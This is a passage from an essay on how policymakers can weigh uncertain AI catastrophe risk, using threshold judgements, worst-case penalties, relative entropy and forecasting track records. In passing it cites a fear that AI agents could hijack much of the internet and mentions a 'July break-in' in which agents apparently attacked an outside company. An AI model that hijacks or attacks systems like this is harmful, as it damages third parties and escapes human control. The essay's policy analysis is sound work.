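The best answer is that the critic only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below a threshold. In the earlier example, a restriction of 0.45 is better than none if the chance of catastrophe is above about 8.5%, so a minister choosing between those two options only has to decide whether the chance is higher than that. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, reports a 2026 survey that asked 111 national security practitioners and policymakers for this kind of comparison. 61% put the chance of a catastrophe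 caused by AI at or above their own limit for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI.

This answer doesn't cover a minister who can't tell whether the risk is above or below 8.5%, because she cannot vet the worst case. If she still favours restriction, she must have some other reason, such as a refusal to risk irreversible losses. She can defend that principle openly, but publishing a worst-case probability wouldn't strengthen her case.

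People may also find a catastrophe implausible only because it has never happened. Forecasters have already made a similar mistake about what AI can do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Across four such measures of progress, they gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%. But the same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their errors about AI don't mean that everyone should raise their estimates of strange events in general.

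A fairer test would require critics to say which step in the story would fail. Amodei fears that AI agents could hijack much of the internet. A critic might argue that the agents could not stay hidden long enough, or that engineers could disconnect the infected machines. The July break-in makes it harder to argue that agents would never attack an outside company. A catastrophe without a precedent can pass this test if it has a clear mechanism. An alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention as a risk that governments sensibly ignore, has neither a precedent nor a clear mechanism. But an inventive writer can find a mechanism for almost anything, so passing the test is a reason to investigate further but only slight evidence that the event is likely.

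The most practical objection is that advocates can choose the baseline and the penalty to get the answer they want. In the example, a baseline risk of 5% and a ξ of 5 give a restriction of 0.45 and a worst-case risk of 13.6%. A baseline of 1% and a ξ of about 1.9 give the same restriction and a worst-case risk of 14.7%. An advocate who wants 0.45 can start from a baseline that sounds moderate and adjust the penalty until the restriction reaches 0.45. Opponents of restriction can also get the answer they want by choosing a very low baseline or letting the adversary change only the risk of falling behind China.

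Publishing relative entropy would expose the first manoeuvre. Moving the catastrophe risk from 5% to 13.6% takes a relative entropy of about 0.05, while moving it from 1% to 14.7% takes 0.27. It would also help if advocates took the baseline from a source they do not control, such as the LEAP forecasts, and fixed the penalty before calculating the policy. They should apply the same penalty to their opponents' fears. Someone could still choose a panel because its forecasts suit them, but anyone with the losses and the formula can rerun the calculation with another baseline. The two sides can then argue about why their baselines differ.
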